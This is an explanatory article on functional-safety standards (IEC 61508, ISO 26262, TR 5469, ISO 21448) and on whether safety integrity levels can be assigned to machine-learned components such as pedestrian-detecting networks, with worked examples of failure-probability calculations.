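# Can safety integrity levels be assigned to machine-learned components?

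## What a safety integrity level is and how it is set

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably a piece of protective equipment must do its job, with 4 the most demanding. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Engineers use them in chemical plants, on railways, in machine shops and, in an adapted form, in cars. To justify a grade, engineers collect figures on how often hardware parts break, and show that they specified, wrote and tested the software by disciplined methods.

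Machine learning fits neither kind of evidence well. For example, an engineer can now use a neural network that recognises people in camera images to stop a machine when somebody walks into its path. A training procedure derived the network's behaviour from example pictures, so nobody wrote the rules it follows. The network does not wear out as a valve does, and nobody can review it line by line like a program. Engineers, certifiers and standards committees disagree about whether such a component can carry a SIL and what evidence would justify one. The dispute also matters for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, because any scheme for certifying their behaviour would need similar evidence.

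### A tank with an automatic shutdown

SILs come from the field of functional safety. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to the standard, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A heat sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor is an example, but heat-resistant insulation around the same motor is not, even though it may protect against the same hazard. A safety function is meant to keep equipment in a safe state, or bring it to one, when a given hazard arises.

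*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a tank in which gas separates from liquid. If a valve on the outlet closes by mistake, pressure builds up and the tank may explode. To prevent this, engineers install a pressure sensor, a small safety computer and a valve on the inlet. When the pressure passes a limit, the computer closes the inlet valve. The sensor, computer and valve together carry out one safety function, and the SIL applies to that function rather than to the equipment itself.

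How dependable must the shutdown be? Suppose that the outlet closes by mistake 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the tank would burst every time if nothing intervened. Suppose also that the plant's owner can tolerate a burst no more than 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The largest share of these occasions on which the shutdown may fail is

0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005,

which is one occasion in 200. This share is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails dangerously when something calls on it. IEC 61508 sorts PFDs into bands, each a factor of ten wide. The value 0.005 lies between 0.001 and 0.01, and that band is SIL 2.

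A plant can estimate one input to the division, how often a valve closes by mistake, from its own records or from handbooks of failure data. Someone has to decide the other input, the tolerable rate. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on this step, treats it as the rate at which people accept harm of a stated severity, given the current values of society. The report also allows that other considerations may override the arithmetic, often for good reasons. In offshore oil and gas, according to Lundteigen, companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss is typically ten times stricter.

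The division above assumes that the shutdown is the tank's only protection. In Lundteigen's version, the tank also has a mechanical relief valve, the outlet closes once a year, and the owner needs to cut the frequency of overpressure by a factor of 1,000. The relief valve cuts it by a factor of 10, so the shutdown must cut it by a further factor of 100. The shutdown's PFD can therefore be at most 0.01, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter SIL 2. The relief valve gets no SIL because it contains no electronics and falls outside the standard. The two factors can be multiplied only if the protections fail independently, so the calculation would be wrong if a single fault could disable both.

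When several causes can lead to the same accident, analysts add up their contributions. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank with its existing protections would have one overpressure accident in 833 years, but the limit is one in 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.05, which needs only SIL 1, reduces the frequency to one in 16,667 years.

PFD suits functions that the plant needs less than once a year on average. For functions used more often or continuously, IEC 61508 sets limits on the average rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

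| SIL | PFD, for functions needed less than once a year | PFH, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's guide gives an example that belongs in the right-hand column, a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second, and it must reach SIL 2. If cleaners lift the cover several times a day, SIL 2 means a PFH below 10⁻⁶, or less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years of operation. The limits in the two columns give about the same accident rate at roughly one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand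 a year allows 0.01 accidents a year, which is close to 10⁻⁶ per hour when divided by 8,760 hours.

A function with a PFD of 0.1 or worse has no SIL, which is why analysts credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Lundteigen reports that engineers regard a PFD below 0.00001 as unrealistic and redesign the plant instead. Some industries avoid even SIL 4, though many railway signalling functions depend on it.

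### Levels for road vehicles

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. In place of the SIL it has the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), graded from A to D with D the strictest, and the way to the grade is different. Analysts take a malfunction, imagine it happening in a particular driving situation, and put the result into three sets of classes:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
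- Exposure is how much of the time a car spends in that situation. It runs from E1, very rarely, to E4, more than a tenth of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 in 100 drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 in 100 could.

ISO 26262 assigns a grade to each of the 36 combinations in a table, and adding the three class numbers gives the same grades. For example, loss of braking on all wheels can kill (S3), can happen in everyday driving (E4), and is something the driver can do little about (C3), so the sum is 10 and the grade is ASIL D.

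| Sum of class numbers | Grade | Target for random hardware failures | Common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ per hour | loss of braking on all wheels |
| 9 | ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ per hour | loss of braking on the rear wheels only |
| 8 | ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (recommended only) | failure of brake lights |
| 7 | ASIL A | none | failure of tail lights |
| 6 or less | QM | none | ordinary quality management is enough |

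An ASIL does not depend on how often the malfunction occurs, whereas the analyst in the tank example needed to know how often the outlet valve closes by mistake. Exposure concerns the driving situation, and the grade reflects how bad the outcome would be if the malfunction happened in that situation. The hourly target comes afterwards, as a requirement for the hardware designer to meet. ISO 26262 also lets designers split a requirement between two redundant elements under certain conditions.

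There is no official conversion between SILs and ASILs. Suppliers often treat ASIL D as comparable to SIL 3, and the hardware target for ASIL D is at the boundary between the SIL 3 and SIL 4 bands. But the two scales use different procedures to set their grades, and a component that meets one standard does not automatically meet the other.

### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

The hourly targets in the vehicle table cover only random hardware failures. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, gives the usual definition of such a failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. For example, contacts corrode, springs weaken and insulation breaks down. Nobody can tell when a particular pressure sensor will fail, but a thousand sensors of the same type will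 fail at a fairly steady rate. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, from the drilling industry, likewise describes a single failure as unpredictable but notes that the rate may be predictable, which lets engineers calculate probabilities.

A systematic failure, by contrast, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, takes this definition from IEC 61508. Lundteigen gives the example of shutdown valves whose actuators are too weak to close them under real conditions. Replacing such an actuator with a new one of the same type does not fix the problem. Similarly, a programming error may stay hidden for years, then produce the same failure each time the same circumstances recur.

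The distinction between systematic and random failures is less sharp than the definitions imply. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the definitions mystifying and the one for random failures incomplete. Morgan's example was stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory. Such an event happens at a random time, yet no part has obviously degraded. The disagreement is much wider for learned components, where engineers dispute whether a network's errors are systematic or random.

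With random failures a designer can calculate. Suppose that the sensor, computer and valve of the tank's shutdown together suffer dangerous failures at a rate λ of one per million hours, and that none of these failures shows itself until somebody tests the function. Technicians run a test once a year, every τ = 8,760 hours, and repair what they find. On average a failure occurs halfway between two tests, so each one leaves the tank unprotected for about half the interval. The average PFD is then approximately

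λτ ÷ 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044,

which satisfies the requirement of 0.005. With a test only every second year the PFD would be about 0.0088. The shutdown would still fall in the SIL 2 band, but it would miss the figure that the risk analysis called for. A band is coarse, and where an exact target exists it is the target that counts.

Testing more often lowers the PFD, but Lundteigen points out that this compensates for unreliable equipment rather than making it more reliable. It also helps little against systematic failures. For example, if the technicians always test at low pressure, the weak actuator will pass every year.

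Good field data for estimating λ take time to gather. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, that a manufacturer should have 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications before relying on field experience. A thousand devices need 3.4 years to accumulate that much, and a change to their hardware or software can make the data invalid. IEC 61508 therefore supplements the calculation with limits on what a designer may do with a single device, in case the failure rates are too optimistic. For example, a smart pressure sensor is complex enough that nobody knows all the ways it can fail. If 85 per cent of its failures are either harmless or revealed by its own diagnostics, the usual rules allow one such sensor in a SIL 1 function and require two for SIL 2.

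This arithmetic does not apply to the software in the safety computer. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that these controllers could replace electromechanical relays. A relay circuit was easy to understand and check, but a fault in a program could stay hidden until an unusual operating condition exposed it. IEC 61508 addressed this by prescribing how people must develop the software. They specify what it must do, develop that into an architecture, modules and code, and then test each stage against the specification it came from. Independent assessors review the result.

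The prescriptions become stricter as the SIL rises. Lundteigen reproduces several of the standard's tables, in which "highly recommended" means that a developer who omits a method must explain why. A programming language that allows strong automatic checks is highly recommended at every level. Systematic analysis of error-prone language features has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 and is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Developers must document each step at every level, with low thoroughness expected at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

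This work lets the developer claim a systematic capability for the software, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, but it does not produce a failure rate. Systematic capability expresses the confidence that an element is sufficiently free of systematic faults for use in a function of the corresponding SIL, provided its users follow the instructions in its safety manual. In a chain without redundancy, the element with the lowest systematic capability limits the SIL that the whole function can achieve.

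A claim of SIL 2 for the tank's shutdown therefore requires a calculated PFD for the hardware, compliance with the rules on redundancy, and a record of disciplined work. That work is supposed to keep the effect of systematic failures negligible compared with the calculated PFD. The standard pairs stricter methods with a tenfold lower failure rate at each step up the scale, but no calculation derives the rate from the methods. Engineers accept the pairing based on judgement and experience with software that people specified and wrote.

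### Learned components and the three meanings of assigning a SIL

A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting it to data. The term also covers the processing that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Fitting a neural network means adjusting its parameters, which are numbers, often millions of them. A training program feeds examples to the network, compares its outputs with the right answers and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Developers then usually freeze the parameters, so the network no longer learns in use and normally gives the same output for the same input.

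The computer that runs the network ages like any other, and its random failures have a rate. The network itself is the problem, because much of the prescribed rigour involves checking each stage of the work against a written specification. Lundteigen observes that the specification of an AI system is implicit in its training data. For example, no document describes what a person looks like when crouching behind a pallet in a dark raincoat, so the network can only learn this from the training pictures. There is often no written specification of the network detailed enough to check the work against.

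Whether it follows that nobody can assign a SIL to a learned component depends on what "assigning" means, since people use the word for three different acts.

One is to set a requirement, as dividing 0.0005 by 0.1 did for the tank. IEC's 2022 report describes this step as attaching a safety integrity requirement to a control function already chosen to protect against a hazard. If a machine has to stop when a person comes near, the required PFH depends on how often people come near, how badly the machine could injure them and what chance they have of getting out of the way. The requirement is the same whether a light curtain or a neural network detects them. A learned component therefore adds no special difficulty to setting a SIL requirement for a function.

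Claiming that a component meets the requirement takes evidence for both halves of the requirement, and it is unclear what a network's developer could offer in place of a calculated failure rate or a record of conventional software development. Even for ordinary components, the claim is weaker than it sounds. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's notice on a draft third edition of the standard's first part, includes a note that the standard can apply to part of a safety function but provides no final SIL statement for that part. Strictly, a "SIL 2 sensor" is a sensor suitable for use in a function that has to reach SIL 2.

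The remaining act is to certify that the developer followed a process. The IEC leaves certification against its standards to independent bodies such as Exida and the TÜV companies in Germany. Their certificates can also cover measured or calculated reliability, but for software an assessor can mainly confirm that the developer used the prescribed methods and documented them. Lundteigen describes how manufacturers set out their methods in manuals, which an assessor checks and certifies, because producing the justification from scratch for each delivery would be too costly. Such a certificate can be correct even if the software contains an undiscovered fault. A component might also perform well enough for SIL 2 without any certifier having a procedure to confirm it.

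IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the changes in the standard's third edition, including a clearer separation between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a design achieves. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published version. According to a note on artificial intelligence in BSI's notice on the draft, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs AI software. A manufacturer could therefore make a well-founded SIL claim for a processor built to run neural networks, supported by evidence such as measured failure rates, but the claim would not cover any network that a customer later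 loads onto it.

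## What functional safety standards say about learned components

IEC 61508 contains an entry on artificial intelligence, but engineers disagree about what it covers. The entry is in part 3, on software, in Table A.2, which grades techniques for software architecture design by SIL. Row 5, on artificial intelligence for fault correction, is marked "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. This mark strongly discourages the technique but does not ban it. A developer who wants to use it has to give the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree.

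### Whether the entry covers learned components

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on regulation and critical infrastructure, interprets the entry as covering AI in general. It explains the mark by saying that AI may compromise properties such as correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and testability. On this reading, nobody should build a SIL 2 function around a neural network without an unusually good reason.

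*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues for a narrower reading. At the time, Braband worked for Siemens Mobility, a railway supplier, and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, a certification company. They cite the explanation of the entry in part 7 of the standard, which describes AI as a way to help forecast and correct faults and support maintenance and supervision. The next row of the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same mark and concerns systems that rearrange themselves after a fault. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the standard discourages control systems from using AI to repair themselves because the systems' behaviour would become unpredictable. On this reading, the entry would not cover a network that detects people as its normal task, since the network is not reacting to a fault.

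The committee that wrote the entry on AI in part 7 of IEC 61508 probably did not have learned components in mind. The entry lists as one advantage of AI that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. That fits a program made of explicit rules, but not a network trained on images, whose developers have no such specification.

Even under the narrower reading, the rest of part 3 applies to a network, because the network is still software in a safety function. This includes the expectation of predictable behaviour, which Braband and Schäbe propose to meet statistically, by reserving part of the function's failure budget for the network's errors.

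Other engineers think that the standards rule this out. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists three things that functional safety standards appear to forbid or strongly discourage:

- safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour
- a design with an explicit probability of missing a safety requirement
- repeated learning, which amounts to dynamic reconfiguration.

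Freezing the parameters, as is usual, addresses repeated learning but not the other two, because a frozen network still produces wrong outputs for some inputs.

An error rate on test data is the easiest evidence for the developer of a neural network to produce, but software standards make no provision for it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the way they quantify random hardware failures. MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes both passages. They were meant for programs written by people, where a test result reveals little about the remaining faults. It is not obvious that the same objection applies to a network.

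### How many of the prescribed methods still work

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has no entry like the one in table A.2. *Foreseeing the Impact* calls it the only safety standard its authors know of that allows AI, on the grounds that the standard never mentions AI. This permission is weak, because the standard's software part prescribes dozens of development methods and a network's developer still has to show compliance with them.

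Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked these methods one by one. They counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture in the usual way and that machine learning would supply only single units. Each of the 34 unit-level methods then went into one of three groups:

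- **Usable as it stands.** Testing at the boundary values of an input works on any component, because the tester does not need to know what is inside. Engineers can also inject faults into a network, for example by breaking connections or randomly changing parameters.
- **Usable after adaptation.** In a walk-through, a developer leads colleagues through the code. Nobody can do this directly with a network's parameters, but some other way of examining the network might serve the same purpose.
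- **Not applicable.** The standard forbids using one variable name for several purposes, and a network has no variable names.

About 40 per cent of the unit-level methods did not apply to machine-learned components. Many of the methods that the standard highly recommends applied unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

The result depends on keeping machine learning inside single units. Some developers instead train one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units for an assessor to examine, and any structure found inside the network may change after retraining. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this design.

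Two of the three researchers later asked why methods fail. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, identified two obstacles. One is the missing specification, and the other is that people cannot interpret what is inside a network. Their count covered 83 methods, and they scored separately those for verification (checking a design or its code against the specification, for example by inspection) and those for testing (running the software). A method that the standard recommends at a given ASIL counted once, and a highly recommended method counted twice. The score is

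(total weight of the methods that remain usable) ÷ (total weight of all the methods),

averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Salay and Czarnecki did not score a component with both problems, but a network that recognises people usually has both. A method then has to work despite both problems, so the share of methods that remain cannot be higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing.

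These percentages measure how badly the text of the standard fits a network, not how unsafe the network is. For example, losing the rule on variable names does no harm, but losing the ability to check a component against its specification is serious. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested rewriting the requirements in terms of their purpose. The standard could require accepted ways of making a component easier to understand, without specifying what those are for a network.

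### Specifying part of the behaviour

To address the missing specification, Salay and Czarnecki first propose checking whether machine learning is necessary at all. Engineers can completely specify the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with radar, laser sensors and ordinary programming. They can't do the same for "detect pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can write down everything that makes something a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki would forbid machine learning where the broader requirement is good enough.

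Where developers need machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki want them to specify as much as they can. For a pedestrian detector, a necessary condition is true of every pedestrian, such as being less than 8 feet tall. A sufficient condition guarantees that something is a pedestrian, such as an upright figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, all suitably connected. Developers can also require the output to stay the same when the image changes in certain ways, such as shifting by one pixel. They can use these conditions to choose training data, check the finished network, and reject some of its outputs in operation. A second specification would state what the training and test data must contain.

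The conditions are of limited use for safety. The height limit can expose false alarms, since anything taller than 8 feet is not a pedestrian. False alarms matter because needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. But the more obvious danger is that the network misses a person, which only a sufficient condition can reveal. To apply one, a program has to find arms and legs in the image, and these are as hard to specify as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge this difficulty and discuss one remedy, a simple model of the body as connected parts, but that model also has to be learned partly from examples.

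### What practitioners made of it

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes six workshops with companies in the Swedish car industry, which used camera-based animal detection as the main example. The participants could not settle some basic questions about ISO 26262: whether a network counts as a software unit or a larger component, which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements, and whether misclassifications could count as hardware failures, so that the standard's hourly targets would apply to them.

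Test coverage was another open question. ISO 26262 calls for tests that exercise all of a program's code, which helps to expose untested branches in ordinary software. A typical image network performs much the same arithmetic for every picture, so a handful of pictures can run all of its code. Full code coverage is therefore almost no help in predicting which pictures the network will get wrong.

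Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, including 20 who worked on cars and 14 who worked in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisation considered machine learning particularly difficult to verify, and only 10 thought that their organisation was well prepared. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution. They ranked probabilistic methods last and process guidelines second to last, although these correspond most closely to the two traditional foundations of a SIL.

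The survey is weak evidence. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups. None of the 49 called themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. The answers are also nine years old. Still, they show that people who worked with the standards every day saw the same gaps reported in the method-by-method studies.

### Where the AI is and how well existing standards fit it

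The committees published their first detailed answer in January 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. As a technical report, it gives information and advice but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

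TR 5469 acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers a two-part classification rather than one rule for all AI. The first part is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does and how it can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops a machine when it detects a person |
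| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a shutdown valve |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the logic of a shutdown |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool writes a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller's mistakes make a shutdown necessary more often |
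| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A forecast appears on a separate display |

The second part is the technology class, which depends on how far engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In class I, those standards are enough. In class II, they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find additional methods to achieve them. In class III, engineers cannot do this either.

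Whether a component belongs in class I depends largely on how well people understand the relationship it models. ISO/IEC explain that a model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional safety requirements where science already describes the link between inputs and outputs. A curve fitted to convert a sensor's voltage into a temperature might qualify. Developers often use AI because no such description exists, and compliance is then hard to demonstrate. A network that recognises people could be in class II or class III, depending on whether an assessor considers the additional methods good enough.

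Under TR 5469, existing standards are sufficient for class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III at those levels, TR 5469 gives no set of methods known to reduce the risk enough. At level D, ordinary risk-reduction measures are enough for any class, because the safety function does not depend on the AI.

A learned component is therefore easiest to use at level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an example, an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes dangerous. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, closes the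 valves when hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit of 4 per cent in air. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because its errors cannot stop the shutdown from working.

An assessor could dispute that, because an overly optimistic forecast might persuade operators to wait when they would otherwise have acted, and the shutdown would then have to act more often. Level C covers indirect effects of this kind. The objection is weaker if the risk analysis gave the operators no credit for early action. In either case, the SIL applies to the shutdown, not the learned component.

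For AI inside the safety function, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realization principle, which divides the work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and people, and processing inputs into outputs. For a network that detects people, the stages would be collecting and labelling pictures, training, and running the trained network on camera images. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. In the first stage, they might require enough pictures of crouching people in poor light and have a second team check the labels.

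This gives an assessor a sequence of work to examine, much as the conventional stages of software development do. However, engineers select the properties case by case, so two companies could follow the principle for similar products and produce quite different evidence. The principle also assumes that the component stays the same after approval. ISO/IEC warn that continuous learning undermines the demonstration of safety integrity, because the component gradually moves away from its tested behaviour.

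### The editions still in preparation

ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and for AI as a development tool. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and part 3 will contain examples. BSI also notes that members of the AI and functional safety committees are drafting the specification together.

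ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has not yet been published. Voting and comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft under development. Even after publication, it will not be a complete basis for certification. According to DIN's page, users should apply part 1 together with the relevant functional safety standards, so the SIL would still come from IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it.

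The coming third edition of IEC 61508 may change how assessors treat AI, but table A.2 of the current edition still applies. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. Carmakers also have two companion documents, ISO 21448 on insufficient performance and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in vehicles.

Manufacturers can use a learned component even without a finished standard. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that UK authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety where necessary. Companies usually do this by following standards, but they may argue from first principles where none exist. IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. It also notes that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional standards, so developers need alternative safety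 arguments, and that there is no agreement yet on good practice.

### Grading the rigour of machine learning

Some engineers have tried to fill this gap by grading the rigour of machine learning by level, as IEC 61508 does for conventional software. The DKE, Germany's national commission for electrical standards, has taken an approach centred on process and life cycle, which led to VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a series of application rules for autonomous and cognitive systems. Braband and Schäbe mention an associated 2019 proposal for a quantity λ_AI, analogous to the hardware failure rate λ, but object that it lacked a precise definition. Without one, nobody can measure λ_AI or compare it with a target.

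Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, take account of the difficulty of the task as well as the risk. They first separate the parts of a function that need AI from those that do not. For each AI part, they assess the entropy of the input (roughly, how varied and unpredictable it is) and the non-determinism of the output. They combine these with the SIL from the risk analysis to get an AI-SIL, which determines how rigorous the development must be. A network that interprets camera images would generally need more rigour than one that reads three temperature sensors, even if both serve SIL 2 functions. This is sensible because camera images vary in far more ways than any test set can cover. But the AI-SIL does not establish which development methods would reduce the errors, or by how much.

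Another approach works in the opposite direction, from the requirements a component fulfils to the SIL it could reach. In one such model, for machinery, experts decided how far a component should meet each of 44 requirements at SIL 1, 2 and 3. A small neural network compares a new component's scores with these profiles and selects the closest. The model rated a simple, explainable network as SIL 2 and a deep network without explanations as unsuitable. It rated a deep network with some explanations as SIL 1 on one measure of similarity and unsuitable on another.

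These results mostly reflect the experts' own judgements. Their profile for SIL 3 gave deep learning a score of zero because of the restrictions in IEC 61508, so the model is not independent evidence that deep learning is unsuitable. Nobody had done a hazard and risk analysis for the simple network, but the model still placed it at SIL 2 because good scores elsewhere compensated for the omission. An assessor could not accept that, because the required SIL comes from that analysis.

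None of these proposals includes a measurement showing that more rigorous development produces a network with fewer dangerous errors. The underlying assumption is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki call this the safety assurance principle and adapt it to machine learning, but they do not test it. For conventional software, engineers rely on experience in place of proof. They have much less experience with networks in safety functions, and most of the methods proposed for networks are new.

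IEC 61508's assumption that more rigorous methods lead to fewer dangerous failures would be easier to test on networks than on conventional software, because developers can train a network for the same task many times. Several teams could build networks to detect people near a machine, each following the rules for a different safety integrity level. An independent group would then count the people each network missed in pictures no team had seen. Every team would need the same amount of training data, since extra data could reduce errors without extra rigour. To justify the standard's pairing of methods with failure rates, each step up in level would have to cut dangerous errors by roughly a factor of ten.

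## How SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 handle errors without a fault

A neural network that processes a car's camera images can miss a pedestrian even when the lens is clean, the processor computes correctly and the software matches its design. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so a carmaker could comply with it fully and still have no safety argument covering the pedestrians its network misses.

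ISO 21448 covers errors that occur without a fault. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Work on the standard began in 2016, and ISO released a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules on self-driving functions accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

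### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 traces hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. An insufficiency stays harmless until some circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, turns it into hazardous behaviour. For example, a network that recognises people poorly against a low sun always has this weakness, but it becomes dangerous only when the sun is low and somebody is on the road.

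Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors cannot see the load properly, which is an insufficiency of performance, so the car keeps its usual distance, which is too short if the ice falls. The car may also have an insufficiency of specification if its designers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, one that makes the car swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane or skid.

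The same researchers found that the standard's definitions are circular. ISO 21448 defines hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines. They suggest defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as any potential source of harm. The missing definition matters most to people who want to measure a rate, because two companies can compare rates only if they count the same events.

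### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: tests have shown that the network often misses people against a low sun |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: something unforeseen happens and the car copes | Area 3: something unforeseen makes the network miss a person |

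Developers are supposed to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives a machine learning example of each. The known area includes inputs from outside the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work), and the unknown area includes inputs unlike anything in the training data.

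Engineers can remove a known hazardous scenario by improving the network, adding a sensor or switching the function off when the sun is low. They can shrink the unknown hazardous area only by discovering the scenarios in it. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous area, and the car becomes safer only when engineers deal with that scenario.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, describes the standard's steps. Engineers specify the function and list hazardous ways the whole vehicle could behave, such as braking for no reason. They may drop a behaviour only if every hazard it leads to is harmless or generally controllable. For the others, they set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much remaining risk is tolerable.

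Engineers then search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each behaviour. If they change the design, they start again. Once the design looks good enough, they test it in the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones through exploratory road driving and long fleet trials. A written argument supports the release, and monitoring continues afterwards.

Putze and colleagues point out that the standard requires both a low average risk and no known scenario that could create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. Suppose a network rarely misses pedestrians overall but misses most of those in wheelchairs. Because few pedestrians use wheelchairs, the average could still meet the acceptance criterion, but the developer could not release the system once the problem was known. This safeguard would not help if nobody had tested for the problem.

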